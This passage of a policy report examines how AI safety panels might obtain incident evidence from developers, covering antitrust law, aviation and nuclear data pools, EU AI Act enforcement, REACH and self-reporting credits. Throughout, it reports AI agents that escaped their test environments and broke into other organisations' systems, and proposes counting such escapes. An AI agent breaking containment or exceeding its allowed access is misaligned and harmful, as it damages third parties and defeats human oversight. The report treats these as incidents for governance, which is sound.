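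Someone must also approve the release to the panel. The Forum has so far described sharing only among its members, so they would probably have to change their agreement first. If each member had a veto, the company with 30 escapes could block the whole release. Majority approval would prevent that, but that company could then stop contributing. The members could avoid some of this by deciding which statistics the panel will get before anyone has seen the numbers. An independent auditor could also compare a random sample of each company's submissions with the original records, since the panel could not.

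### What rivals may tell each other

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust law, bans agreements that restrain trade. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) explains that courts treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, as illegal "per se", meaning regardless of any justification. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

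The Supreme Court held in *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978) that exchanging information, even about prices, is not illegal per se. Whether an exchange is legal depends largely on what the companies share. In *Todd v. Exxon* (2001), a federal appeals court revived a suit against 14 oil companies that had shared salary data, partly because the data were recent, detailed and hidden from the employees.

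A developer that sends evidence only to a panel has not agreed on anything with a rival, so antitrust law is hardly an obstacle. The danger arises when a third party connects rivals, which lawyers call a hub-and-spoke conspiracy. In *Toys "R" Us v. FTC* (2000), the retailer had persuaded toy makers to restrict what they sold to its discount competitors, and assured each that the others were doing the same. The court found an illegal agreement among the toy makers, although the retailer had arranged it. The Forum would risk becoming such a hub by telling each member that the others would delay a launch if it did too. A panel should avoid passing such messages between developers, including through panel members who work for one of them.

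Removing company names from shared data may not be enough to avoid antitrust problems. In 2023 the Justice Department sued Agri Stats, which collects data from meat processors, alleging that the company's reports were detailed enough to help the processors coordinate prices and output. Six AI developers could easily identify one another in a table of their planned launch dates, even with the names removed.

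European law is at least as strict. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements and "concerted practices" that restrict competition. In a 2024 case about Portuguese banks, the EU's highest court ruled that exchanging confidential plans can be illegal even without proof that it affected the market. Intermediaries can be liable too. In 2015 the same court upheld a fine on AC-Treuhand, a consultancy that had organised meetings for a chemicals cartel but sold no chemicals.

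A European case about diesel cars closely resembles the problem in AI. BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen held technical meetings on cleaning exhaust fumes, and agreed not to compete on cleaning them better than the law required. In 2021 the European Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen a total of €875 million. Daimler was not fined because it had reported the others. But the Commission did not object to other parts of the cooperation, such as a standard filler neck for the cleaning fluid.

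The line probably falls in a similar place for AI. Developers take little antitrust risk by sharing software flaws, jailbreaks, test methods and counts of past incidents, because each can use them to make a safer product. Sharing test results on an unreleased model is riskier, since they hint at a launch. Sharing launch dates is riskier still, and jointly deciding to hold back a model is the riskiest of all. Felstead thinks a coordinated pause might be the most useful safety measure, but a court could easily treat it as an illegal restriction of output. A good motive might not help, since the Supreme Court refused in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) to consider the engineers' defence that competing on price would lead to unsafe structures.

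Most of the evidence a panel needs therefore carries less antitrust risk, but companies may still hesitate to share it. According to an article in Just Security, employees of leading developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust worries as a central reason for not cooperating more, and the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, told Congress that members "have not had a conversation" about countering distillation. The article's writers had advised the sponsors of a bill to change the law, so they have a stake in this explanation. A company that does not want to share can also use antitrust as an excuse. The Forum's members have exchanged jailbreaks and vulnerabilities since 2025 without any new exemption, so existing law leaves them some room to share.

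### The 2026 dispute over slowing down

The public debate has been about a joint slowdown, the riskiest kind of cooperation under antitrust law. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging developers to slow down together. He asked the US government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). OpenAI's Sam Altman replied that the work did not have to wait for an exemption or legislation. OpenAI's policy chief then said the company had been talking to Anthropic and Google for several weeks (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety*).

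On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed a class action against OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that an agreement to slow down makes their subscriptions less valuable, and they want triple damages and a court order to stop the agreement. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs rely entirely on executives' public statements and press reports. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew they were taking a legal risk.

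If that last argument succeeds, companies will be more reluctant to ask whether a plan is legal. The rest of the case is less threatening to a panel. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own or asking Congress for an exemption, and their complaint is about the pace of development, not sharing incident data. They may also struggle to prove that executives who praised the same idea in public had agreed to anything. A pool should still keep discussions of pace out of its meetings, so that nobody can present an exchange of safety data as part of an agreement to slow down.

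The request for a waiver had little support in Washington. Senator Josh Hawley said "there is no world" in which he would agree to one. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration called the companies' bid "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request a ruse and proposed structured safety talks instead. A pool that excluded smaller developers would strengthen such criticism.

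In November the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked antitrust experts whether rivals that agree to slow down or coordinate releases for safety need special protection from antitrust law. The Chamber's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the agencies would be useful. One recalled the "long history" of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety, and another would have preferred the government to regulate frontier AI directly. The Chamber chose the experts. Because it asked them about slowing down, their answers do not show what they would think of an exemption limited to incident data.

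### Letters, guidelines and statutes

The table compares the main ways to reassure companies that want to share.

| Remedy | What companies would get | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Justice Department review letter or FTC advisory opinion | A statement of whether the agency would challenge a specific plan | Often takes months and does not stop private lawsuits |
| New agency guidelines | General advice on which exchanges are safe | Do not bind private plaintiffs or state governments |
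| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Rule of reason for joint research, and single instead of triple damages | Does not cover agreements to restrict output |
| Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 | An antitrust exemption for sharing cyber threat information | Does not cover most AI risks, and its renewal is uncertain |
| Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act | An exemption for sharing information on AI security risks and, after notice, for coordinated delays | Still only a bill |

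A review letter would probably give enough antitrust protection for pooling incident counts. In 2014 the Justice Department told CyberPoint, a security company, that it did not intend to challenge a platform for businesses to exchange information about cyberattacks anonymously. The Forum could ask for a similar letter that also covered passing pooled figures to a panel. A wait of several months would matter little for an annual report but would make the procedure useless in an emergency. The letter would not stop customers from suing, but they would struggle to show how a count of past incidents had harmed them.

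Guidelines would help companies that cannot afford to negotiate a letter. The Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors in December 2024, and have since asked for comments on a replacement. The agencies issued guidance in April 2014 that antitrust should not obstruct the sharing of cybersecurity threat information, but companies remained uncertain until Congress passed the 2015 exemption.

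Congress let the law behind that exemption lapse on 30 September 2025 and revived it in November with a short extension. ArcaMax reports that political objections to the federal cybersecurity agency have helped delay a long-term renewal, and that a draft House bill would extend the law through fiscal 2035. A company would have to check that the law was in force before relying on it. The law would also protect information about a hacker's attack on a model much more clearly than a report of a model that misbehaved on its own.

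Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced a bill with a broader exemption on 23 July 2026. The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026) covers six kinds of risk, including help with weapons and loss of human control over AI. A company that relied on the exemption in court would have to prove it acted in good faith and almost entirely for security. The bill does not allow companies to exchange price or cost information. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department before delaying a model together, and the department could ask a court to stop a delay that was likely to increase the risks overall.

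Congress could pass the part of the bill on information sharing and drop the part on delays, which has attracted most of the opposition. To cover sharing with an international panel, Congress would also need to clarify who may receive the information. The bill protects exchanges between "non-Federal entities", a term from the 2015 law, which defines it to exclude foreign powers. It is unclear whether a UN panel would qualify. An American statute would not protect companies in Europe, so they would need to check their plans against Article 101 separately.

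### Pooled flight data

American airlines compete with one another but pool their safety data through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing system, which the FAA and the industry set up in 2007. By the early 2020s it had more than 40 member airlines, which together operated about 99% of US airline flights. They contribute recordings from aircraft and reports from employees. MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, holds the data and removes identifying details. Each airline can compare its own record with the pooled average but cannot see a competitor's.

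A board of government and industry representatives decides what MITRE may study. In one early project, analysts found that airliners in the San Francisco Bay area repeatedly set off warnings that they were too close to high ground, and the FAA changed how controllers directed them. No single airline could easily have seen that the cause was the airspace and not its own pilots.

Airlines had several reasons to join. A crash at one airline frightens every airline's passengers, and a small airline has too few flights to spot rare problems on its own. The FAA also paid for much of the system and agreed not to use the data to punish anyone, an assurance like those it gives pilots who report their own mistakes.

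Outsiders see some of the conclusions but not the underlying data. Even the FAA's own inspectors had little access when the Transportation Department's inspector general reviewed the system in 2013. Collecting data also does not guarantee that anyone will notice a danger. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided near a Washington airport in January 2025, killing 67 people, investigators counted 15,214 times in roughly the previous three years when airliners and helicopters had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other near the same airport. The head of the investigating board said that the FAA could have spotted the trend. An AI panel could suggest questions for the people running a data pool to study, even if the panel never saw the records.

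### Secret ratings in nuclear power

After the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. It sends a team to each plant about every two years and rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The institute does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at a private meeting how their plants compare. The operators' mutual insurer also considers the ratings when it sets premiums. If a poor rating raised a plant's $5 million annual premium by 20%, it would cost the plant an extra $1 million a year.

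Pressure from other operators can be harsher than the premium. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after control room staff were found asleep. The institute had criticised the plant for years. In 1988 its president sent a scathing assessment to the owner, Philadelphia Electric, and the company's chairman and president soon left.

The industry's record improved. James Ellis, then head of the institute, told a presidential commission in 2010 that a typical plant had shut down automatically about seven times a year in the early 1980s and had run at 63% of capacity. By 2010 a typical plant had no automatic shutdowns and ran at more than 91%. The institute deserves only part of the credit, because regulators also became stricter and operators earned more from plants that kept running.

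The public has seen very little of the evidence. The institute gave the Nuclear Regulatory Commission reports on safety incidents on condition that they stay confidential. The Critical Mass Energy Project, a consumer group, requested them in 1984, and a federal appeals court ruled in 1992 that the commission could withhold them.

The operators joined because one more serious accident could have closed every reactor in the country, and because their insurer required membership. They also had less to fear from each other than AI developers do. Most were regulated utilities that supplied their own regions and did not compete for customers. An AI developer that learned a rival's weaknesses could use them to win the rival's customers.

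In 1989, three years after the Chernobyl disaster, nuclear operators extended the idea across borders by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators in Moscow, with Soviet and American members. Its teams review plants in other countries and keep their reports confidential. Companies from rival states can therefore inspect each other's safety practices, at least soon after a major accident. But an international panel that received only assurances from such a body would know little more than the public does.

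### A centre for AI incidents

In July 2025 the Trump administration's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information-sharing and analysis centre led by the Department of Homeland Security. Experts support the general idea. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked what the field should do next, with help from more than 20 specialists from industry, government and civil society. Trusted systems for sharing threats and incidents came second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Some of the paper's authors work for companies that sell AI security services, though those companies would benefit less directly from a sharing system than from the audits and security testing the paper also proposes.

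A centre inside Homeland Security would suit warnings about hackers, but it would probably be a poor source for an international panel. American officials would control what it shared, and Chinese developers would be very unlikely to contribute. The Forum could start sooner because it already has contracts and secure channels, but its members would control the evidence and could release only what made them look good.

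An independent organisation like MITRE would be more convincing if it were open to every frontier AI developer and companies held a minority of its board seats. It could begin by collecting the number of agent runs and the number of escapes from each company every quarter, counted under a common definition. It would publish the total, the range and a list of contributors, so that readers could see which companies had not contributed. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will share less if taking part triggers a legal duty to report, so governments should ensure that a submission to the organisation neither triggers such a duty nor replaces a report that the law already requires.

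## Making market access depend on evidence

A pool of evidence contains only what its members agree to put in. A government with a large market can demand more, because it can stop a company from selling its models there until the company provides the evidence. The European Union has gone furthest in using this power over AI. Its AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever it is based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Act therefore covers OpenAI and DeepSeek as well as Mistral, although developers of some open models have fewer duties.

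### What the European Commission can demand

The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to punish companies that break them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and require a company to reduce a risk. Under *Article 101*, it can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €40 billion could be fined up to €1.2 billion. The €15 million limit applies to companies with a turnover below €500 million, so a start-up with a turnover of €100 million could be fined up to 15% of its turnover.

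The Commission can impose these fines for unsafe conduct, and also for refusing access to a model or supplying incomplete or misleading information. By contrast, a company can send a panel a partial answer at no legal risk.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows access to source code, model weights and the infrastructure that runs the model, at every level available to the company's own employees. The Commission can make the company switch off logging so that the company cannot see what the evaluators test. It can also appoint outside experts, who must keep what they learn secret, and the company can object if it thinks an expert is not independent. In effect, the Commission can order something close to the embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised voluntarily.

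Under *Article 93* of the EU AI Act, the European Commission can request that a company restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for ignoring the request. In an emergency, the Commission can order a company to keep a model off the market before opening a case. This seems to conflict with what Barry Scannell, a technology lawyer, told MLex (2026), that the AI Office cannot restrict models from the European market. But he also makes the good point that a ban matters less if people can still reach the model online. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, adds in Soares (2026), *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that a company could say it had shut down the model and was now using another.

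The European Commission plans to start with technical discussions with companies, its "first tool of choice", rather than bans, and keeps its formal powers for cases where these fail. It also has few staff. The unit responsible had 36 when the powers took effect, according to The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday*, and Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor companies.

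The prospect of these powers may have encouraged companies to share evidence before the powers took effect. In the spring, the Commission wanted to examine Anthropic's Mythos model but could only request access. A spokesperson said the Commission would "ensure" access from August if needed, IAPP reported. OpenAI had already given the Commission access to one of its new models. Before August, Anthropic offered Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, according to Pisonero Hernández. Both companies also wanted European customers to trust their products, so it is hard to say how much the August deadline influenced them.

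### The Code of Practice

The Act gives little detail on how to test a model for severe risks. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025 and which companies can follow to show that they comply. Charnock and colleagues note that signatories must ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models. A company can skip outside evaluation only if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. Companies could use the second exception as an excuse, since few organisations can do this work.

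Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the Code in summer 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the duty on outside evaluation. Meta refused, arguing that the Code went beyond the Act, and no Chinese developer was among the first signatories. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show in its own way that its methods are adequate.

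### Whether the evidence can reach a panel

The Commission could soon hold much of the evidence that the international panels want, but it probably cannot share it with them. *Article 78*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities of third countries" if a confidentiality arrangement is in place. The UN panel is not a regulator and does not belong to any country. The *International AI Safety Report* does not qualify either, even though officials advise its writers.

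Two other rules in the article make the Commission a poor source of data for a panel. The Commission may request only data that are strictly necessary for its own work, so it could not ask a panel's questions unless it also needed the answers. It must also delete the data once it no longer needs them, so records of how often agents escaped in 2026 might be gone by the time a panel asked for them in 2029.

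Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for not distinguishing between publishing a secret and disclosing it to authorities under strict legal duties. Sharing evidence with an international panel fits neither category well.

Article 78 protects secrets but not every conclusion drawn from them, so the Commission could still publish a summary of an evaluation, which a panel could then cite as existing research. A company could also consent to disclosure or send the panel a copy itself, although the panel could not offer the same legal protection.

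The EU's scientific panel might help get the questions asked. Its members have signed confidentiality declarations, and on 9 October they held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents, according to the European Commission. *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, explains that the panel can ask the Commission to request information from a company if a third of the panel's members support doing so. UN panel members could suggest a topic to their European counterparts, who could pursue it if their own work required it, but the UN members would still see only what the EU published.

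### The inquiries into escaped agents

The Commission's first real test concerns the agents from OpenAI and Anthropic that left their test environments and broke into other organisations' systems. Both companies told the Commission about the incidents before the public knew, according to an official quoted by Euronext, and later handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports, citing Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), that the AI Office judged these documents insufficient and sent formal requests.

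Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing to open formal investigations that month, though the decision could slip to January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

The companies have a serious legal defence. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) quotes the provision that exempts "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Some of the models involved were unreleased and still being tested by the companies. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation focused on the moment of sale, and that nobody agrees on how it applies before then.

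The Commission reads the law more broadly. It says a company's duties last from the start of a model's main training run until the model's retirement, and it told MLex that even internal use might count as placing a model on the market. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions. The companies can truthfully reply that they never meant to test anything in the real world, but a rule that depended on their intentions would protect those with the weakest containment.

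If the exemption applies, the EU can't compel evidence about a model until the company is ready to sell it, and panels know least about unreleased models. If the Commission's reading prevails, the Commission's powers apply from training onward.

The dispute also affects what companies will volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic reported early and may still face investigations. But not reporting can draw attention too. OpenAI's failure to file a required report about an incident in May, when its models interacted with RubyGems, a library of shared software, itself became news. Brussels has acknowledged the failure, Soares writes.

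The rules also discourage companies from volunteering evidence. If Anthropic gave the European Commission evidence for a case against OpenAI, OpenAI's outside lawyers and technical experts could normally read it in full, although OpenAI's employees could not. Under the Commission's regulation, a company that volunteers documents agrees to this access.

### When a company complies, waits or leaves

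A hypothetical calculation shows how much leverage a market provides. Suppose a developer earns €2 billion a year in the EU and faces a maximum fine of €1.2 billion. Handing over the evidence costs €150 million in staff time and exposed secrets. A 10% chance that the evidence reveals a breach and leads to a fine of half the maximum adds an expected cost of €60 million. If the company complies, it can expect to keep €1.79 billion.

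If the developer refuses but keeps selling, it risks the maximum fine and the loss of a year's profit. The table compares the results with those in a small country where the developer earns €100 million and the maximum fine is €15 million. The cost of exposed secrets is the same in both places, because a rival can use a secret no matter where it leaked.

| Market | Chance of enforcement | Complies | Refuses but keeps selling | Leaves |
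|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 40% | **€1,790m** | €720m | 0 |
| EU | 5% | €1,790m | **€1,840m** | 0 |
| Small country | 40% | −€51m | **€54m** | 0 |
| Small country | 100% | −€51m | −€15m | **0** |

In the EU, the company complies as long as the chance of enforcement is above about 7%. The small country gets no evidence either way, because the company ignores the rule if enforcement is weak and leaves if it is strict. The country would do better to ask for a copy of the file the company had already prepared for the EU, or to join with other countries. Ten such countries that accepted a single file would together offer the company €1 billion in profit, at a cost still close to €150 million.

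A company may also delay a product until its evidence is less sensitive. Suppose a new model would earn €50 million a month in the EU, and that submitting its test results before launch would cost the company €200 million because they could alert competitors. After the model has been on sale in the United States for two months, the results are less sensitive and submitting them costs €40 million. Waiting therefore costs €140 million, including €100 million in lost EU earnings, so the company launches in the EU two months late. If the model earned €100 million a month there, waiting would cost €240 million and the company would launch at once.

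Companies have done all three with AI products, mostly over privacy and competition rules. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, made changes the authority requested, and restored the service about four weeks later. That June, Google postponed the EU launch of its Bard chatbot after the Irish regulator said it had not received a detailed briefing or an assessment of the privacy risks. Google launched Bard there in July. Of these cases, Bard's is the closest to a panel's problem, because the regulator lacked evidence and a short delay was enough to get it.

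Apple kept its Apple Intelligence features off European iPhones for about five months after their American launch, blaming EU competition law. Meta went further in July 2024 and said it would not offer its next multimodal Llama models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU, citing what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Meta gave those models away, so it had little direct revenue to lose by withholding them. Such announcements are also a way to lobby, so governments shouldn't assume that every threat to leave is sincere.

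### "No data, no market" for chemicals

The EU has used this method on a much larger scale with chemicals. Under REACH, a law in force since 2007, a company must register any substance it makes in or imports into the EU in quantities of at least one tonne a year. The registration must describe the substance's properties and hazards, and larger quantities require more tests. An article titled "No data, no market" bars the company from selling the substance without a registration.

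By the last main deadline for REACH, the EU's chemicals law, in 2018, about 13,600 companies had submitted data in nearly 90,000 registrations covering some 21,500 substances. Many of these substances had been on sale for decades with little public information about their safety. The Commission estimated that registrations for the first two deadlines, in 2010 and 2013, cost companies between €2.3 billion and €2.6 billion, or roughly €70,000 per registration. Few companies would give up the European market to save that amount, though some dropped substances they sold in small quantities.

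Companies submitted many registrations, but the quality was often poor. The European Chemicals Agency, which runs the system, found important safety information missing from about three-quarters of the registrations it checked in 2018. It had picked doubtful files, so the overall share was probably lower. A company received its registration number once its file counted as complete, and could usually keep selling while the agency disputed the contents. The law originally required the agency to check only 5% of files, and the target rose to 20% in 2019.

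An AI rule could easily have the same problem. A developer could submit a long report on time, based on tests too weak to find anything alarming, and start selling its model. The Commission can fine the developer for misleading information, but only if someone notices it. REACH also took 11 years to get to its last main deadline. That was tolerable for solvents, which do not change, but an AI model may be obsolete before anyone has checked its file.

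Unlike the AI Act, REACH lets its agency give confidential information to an international organisation. Article 120 requires an agreement that protects the information and serves cooperation on chemicals law. The EU could add a similar clause to Article 78 of the AI Act, covering scientific assessment as well as regulation. The UN panel would then need confidentiality rules good enough for the EU to sign such an agreement.

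### Where the leverage runs out

The American government can make enforcement expensive for other governments. In June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax just before the first payments were due. That December, the US Trade Representative threatened European service companies with fees and restrictions if the EU continued what the Trade Representative called discrimination against American firms, and named Mistral, SAP and Spotify among possible targets. If the Commission expected a €1.2 billion fine to provoke tariffs costing European exporters €5 billion, it might not impose the fine. Developers would know this and lower their estimate of the chance of enforcement, perhaps below the 7% needed to make compliance worthwhile.

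The Chemical Weapons Convention's trade restrictions were harder to resist, because many countries applied them together.

A model that a company never sells is the hardest case. The AI Act's preamble says that the duties should not apply to a model used purely for internal processes, if these are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. This exemption would not cover an agent that breaks into another company's computers, because that affects somebody's rights. It might cover a model that designs its successor, though the Commission could argue that the model is essential to the product that follows. A government could require evidence about a company's internal models before allowing it to sell its public ones, but the EU has not clearly done this.

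### American states and the Manchester Compact

American states can impose duties on developers directly, and most of the leading American developers are based in California. Under Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 law, large frontier developers must publish a framework that explains how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. They must also hire a third party every year to independently audit whether they comply with the law, Charnock and colleagues report. This lets outsiders examine a company regularly, without waiting for a launch or an accident. But an auditor who checks whether a company follows its own framework may not assess whether the framework is any good. The audits will be useful to a panel only if companies publish enough of the results.

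State laws are also vulnerable. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Their penalties can also be small. California's SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million per violation, less than a thousandth of the EU fine in the example above.

On 30 November 2026 the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a broader agreement on AI, the "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Prime Minister Andy Burnham has indicated that these principles should come before a British AI law, according to Business Quarter, so for now Britain is not offering to set conditions on access to its own market.

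The G20 includes the United States, China and the EU, and no frontier developer could afford to leave all three markets. But the G20 works by consensus, and the American government opposes strict regulation, so the compact will probably not include a condition of sale. Its members could still agree on a common format for incident reports and name the international panels as recipients of a version without trade secrets. Countries that wanted to go further could then require companies to file these reports before selling models to their public services, which would not require new powers over the rest of the market.

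## Regulatory credit and reciprocity

Governments can reward developers for sharing evidence, as well as shut them out of a market for withholding it. A regulator might give regulatory credit by accepting tests that a company has already run for another country, or by reducing the fine for a problem that the company reported itself. Rivals can also reward a developer by sharing their own evidence in return.

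### One test for many regulators

Chemical companies have had one kind of regulatory credit since 1981, when the OECD adopted its *Decision of the Council concerning the Mutual Acceptance of Data*. If a company tests a chemical in one member country using the OECD's methods and quality rules, every other member must accept the data. Each government still decides which tests to require and what the results mean. A German regulator cannot make a company repeat a properly conducted Japanese study, but it can use the study's results to ban a chemical that Japan allows.

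Mutual Acceptance of Data covers the OECD's 38 members and seven other countries, which the OECD lists as Argentina, Brazil, India, Malaysia, Singapore, South Africa and Thailand. China has not joined.

According to the OECD's *Saving Costs in Chemicals Management*, this system and related work save governments and companies about €309.5 million a year, mostly on pesticides. Testing a new pesticide costs about €21.5 million, and companies sell the average one in 3.5 regions. Without the system, each additional region would reject an estimated 35% of the data. Repeating those tests would cost 2.5 × 35% × €21.5 million, or about €18.8 million per pesticide. With 11 new pesticides a year, the system saves about €207 million annually. The 35% estimate is weak because it comes from a survey of companies that benefit from the system. At 20%, the 
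saving would be about €118 million.

An AI version would first need common test methods. The OECD has more than 160 for chemicals, while AI developers do not agree on which results should trigger action. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed a simulated cyberattack in 2 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI added safeguards because the model had crossed the company's own threshold. Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts but crossed no threshold, because Anthropic had none for cyberattacks, according to *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026). Anthropic voluntarily restricted access to Mythos anyway.

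Foreign regulators would also have to trust the people who ran the tests. Under the OECD's quality rules for chemical safety tests, one named person is responsible for each study, staff who did not run the study check it, and the laboratory keeps the raw data. Government inspectors check that laboratories follow these rules. A developer could adopt similar rules, but it would need inspectors too. Governments would also have to agree on which changes to a model require a new test, because developers keep training their models after testing, whereas a chemical stays the same.

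Mutual acceptance of test results would probably save developers little at first, because few governments require tests for severe risks. Suppose a set of tests costs €5 million and three more countries would each otherwise make the developer repeat 40% of it. Mutual acceptance would save the developer €6 million, far less than the €150 million cost of handing over evidence in the earlier EU example. Launching sooner may be worth more, since one extra month in a market where the model earns €50 million a month would bring in far more than the savings on tests.

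Governments could include an international panel by accepting a shared file only if the developer also sent the panel a version without trade secrets. Common rules have some support even without a panel. Bommasani and colleagues called harmonisation between jurisdictions critical to reducing the burden on developers.

### Lower penalties for self-reported problems

Since 1995, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has reduced penalties for companies that report their own violations. Its fines usually have two parts, one based on how serious the violation was and one that recovers what the company gained from it. Under the EPA's audit policy, a company that meets nine conditions does not pay the first part, and the agency does not recommend criminal prosecution.

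The company must find the violation through a systematic audit or compliance system rather than through monitoring that the law already requires. It must tell the EPA within 21 days, and before a regulator would probably have learned of the problem some other way. It must also prevent a recurrence, cooperate with the agency and fix the problem, usually within 60 days. Violations do not qualify if they are repeats, caused serious harm, may have created an imminent danger or broke an existing order.

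If the company meets every condition except the systematic audit, the gravity part of the fine falls by 75%. For a $1.5 million fine that includes $1 million for gravity, the company would then pay $750,000, compared with $500,000 if it met every condition.

OpenAI would have struggled to qualify under rules like these. It knew about the Medicare breach for at least 29 days before telling Australia, and Hugging Face reported the intrusion into its own systems before OpenAI did.

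Nearly 28,000 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1995 and 2020, according to EPA figures quoted by EHS Daily Advisor. But in the early years they mostly disclosed minor ones. Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004), in *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed with those that the EPA found through its usual enforcement. Failures to report or keep records made up 91.5% of the disclosed violations and 17.0% of those the EPA found. In one batch of 600 violations that the EPA publicised, 511 concerned a telephone company that had not notified the authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. The fines for disclosed violations were also smaller, even before the discount.

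Companies may have disclosed small problems and hidden large ones, as critics of such credit would expect. The figures do not prove this, because audits may find missing paperwork more easily than leaking pipes. The rule denying discounts for violations that caused serious harm might also have discouraged companies from disclosing them. The EPA refused a discount on that ground fewer than a dozen times in 25 years, but companies that expected a refusal may never have applied.

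Regulators seem to learn something about a company from its self-reporting. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that companies that disclosed violations and committed to policing themselves later improved their compliance and environmental performance, and that regulators shifted enforcement away from them. A 2008 version of the research found such effects only at facilities with clean records. Among 178 facilities in the chemical industry, those that used the self-reporting policy had much the same later trend in toxic emissions as those that did not.

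The size of the discount for reporting a violation matters less than the chance of getting caught. A company that reports and gets 75% off pays a quarter of the fine for certain. If it stays silent and has a 10% chance of getting caught, its expected fine is a tenth of the full amount. The discount therefore attracts only companies that think their chance of getting caught is above 25% or that value the regulator's goodwill.

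Evidence is mixed on whether inspections lead companies to disclose more. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2007) cites research in which facilities disclosed more after recent inspections. *Corporate self-policing and the environment* compared 551 companies that used the policy with 551 that had violations but did not use it, and found no evidence that inspections made a difference. The question has become more pressing since December 2025, when an EPA memo put compliance ahead of aggressive enforcement, according to *Client Notice EPA Memorandum* (Fish and Walkley, 2026). If companies expect fewer fines, a discount on fines is worth less to them.

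An AI regulator could discourage selective disclosure by giving credit only for a complete list of incidents and checking a random sample of the company's logs against that list. It should also offer some credit for serious incidents, perhaps half the usual penalty reduction, because a panel most needs to know about them.

### Credit in current AI law

Existing laws give developers some credit for good conduct, but the four in the table do not mention evidence given to an international panel.

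| Law | What counts in a company's favour | Could help for a panel count? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The European Commission considers commitments under the Code of Practice, or made during a case, when it fines a developer of general-purpose models | Only indirectly |
| Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act (2025) | A company has a defence if it discovers its own violation through testing or outside feedback | Perhaps, if the panel's feedback revealed the violation |
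| California's SB 53 | Meeting a federal standard for incident reports can replace reporting to the state, if California has approved that standard | No |
| China's Administrative Penalty Law | Authorities reduce penalties for a company that confesses a violation they did not know about | No, because the company must confess to the authorities |

The EU comes closest to rewarding developers for working with outside assessors, through its Code of Practice, which requires independent evaluators. The AI Act also requires national authorities to consider cooperation and self-reporting when they set fines for other AI systems, but the article on fines for general-purpose models mentions neither. The Commission could probably fill that gap with guidance, which could also state that sending an international panel the same evidence would count in a developer's favour.

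The Texas defence is broader but less relevant, because the law mainly bans AI systems built for particular harmful purposes, such as encouraging suicide or discriminating unlawfully. An agent's escape from a test environment would rarely violate it.

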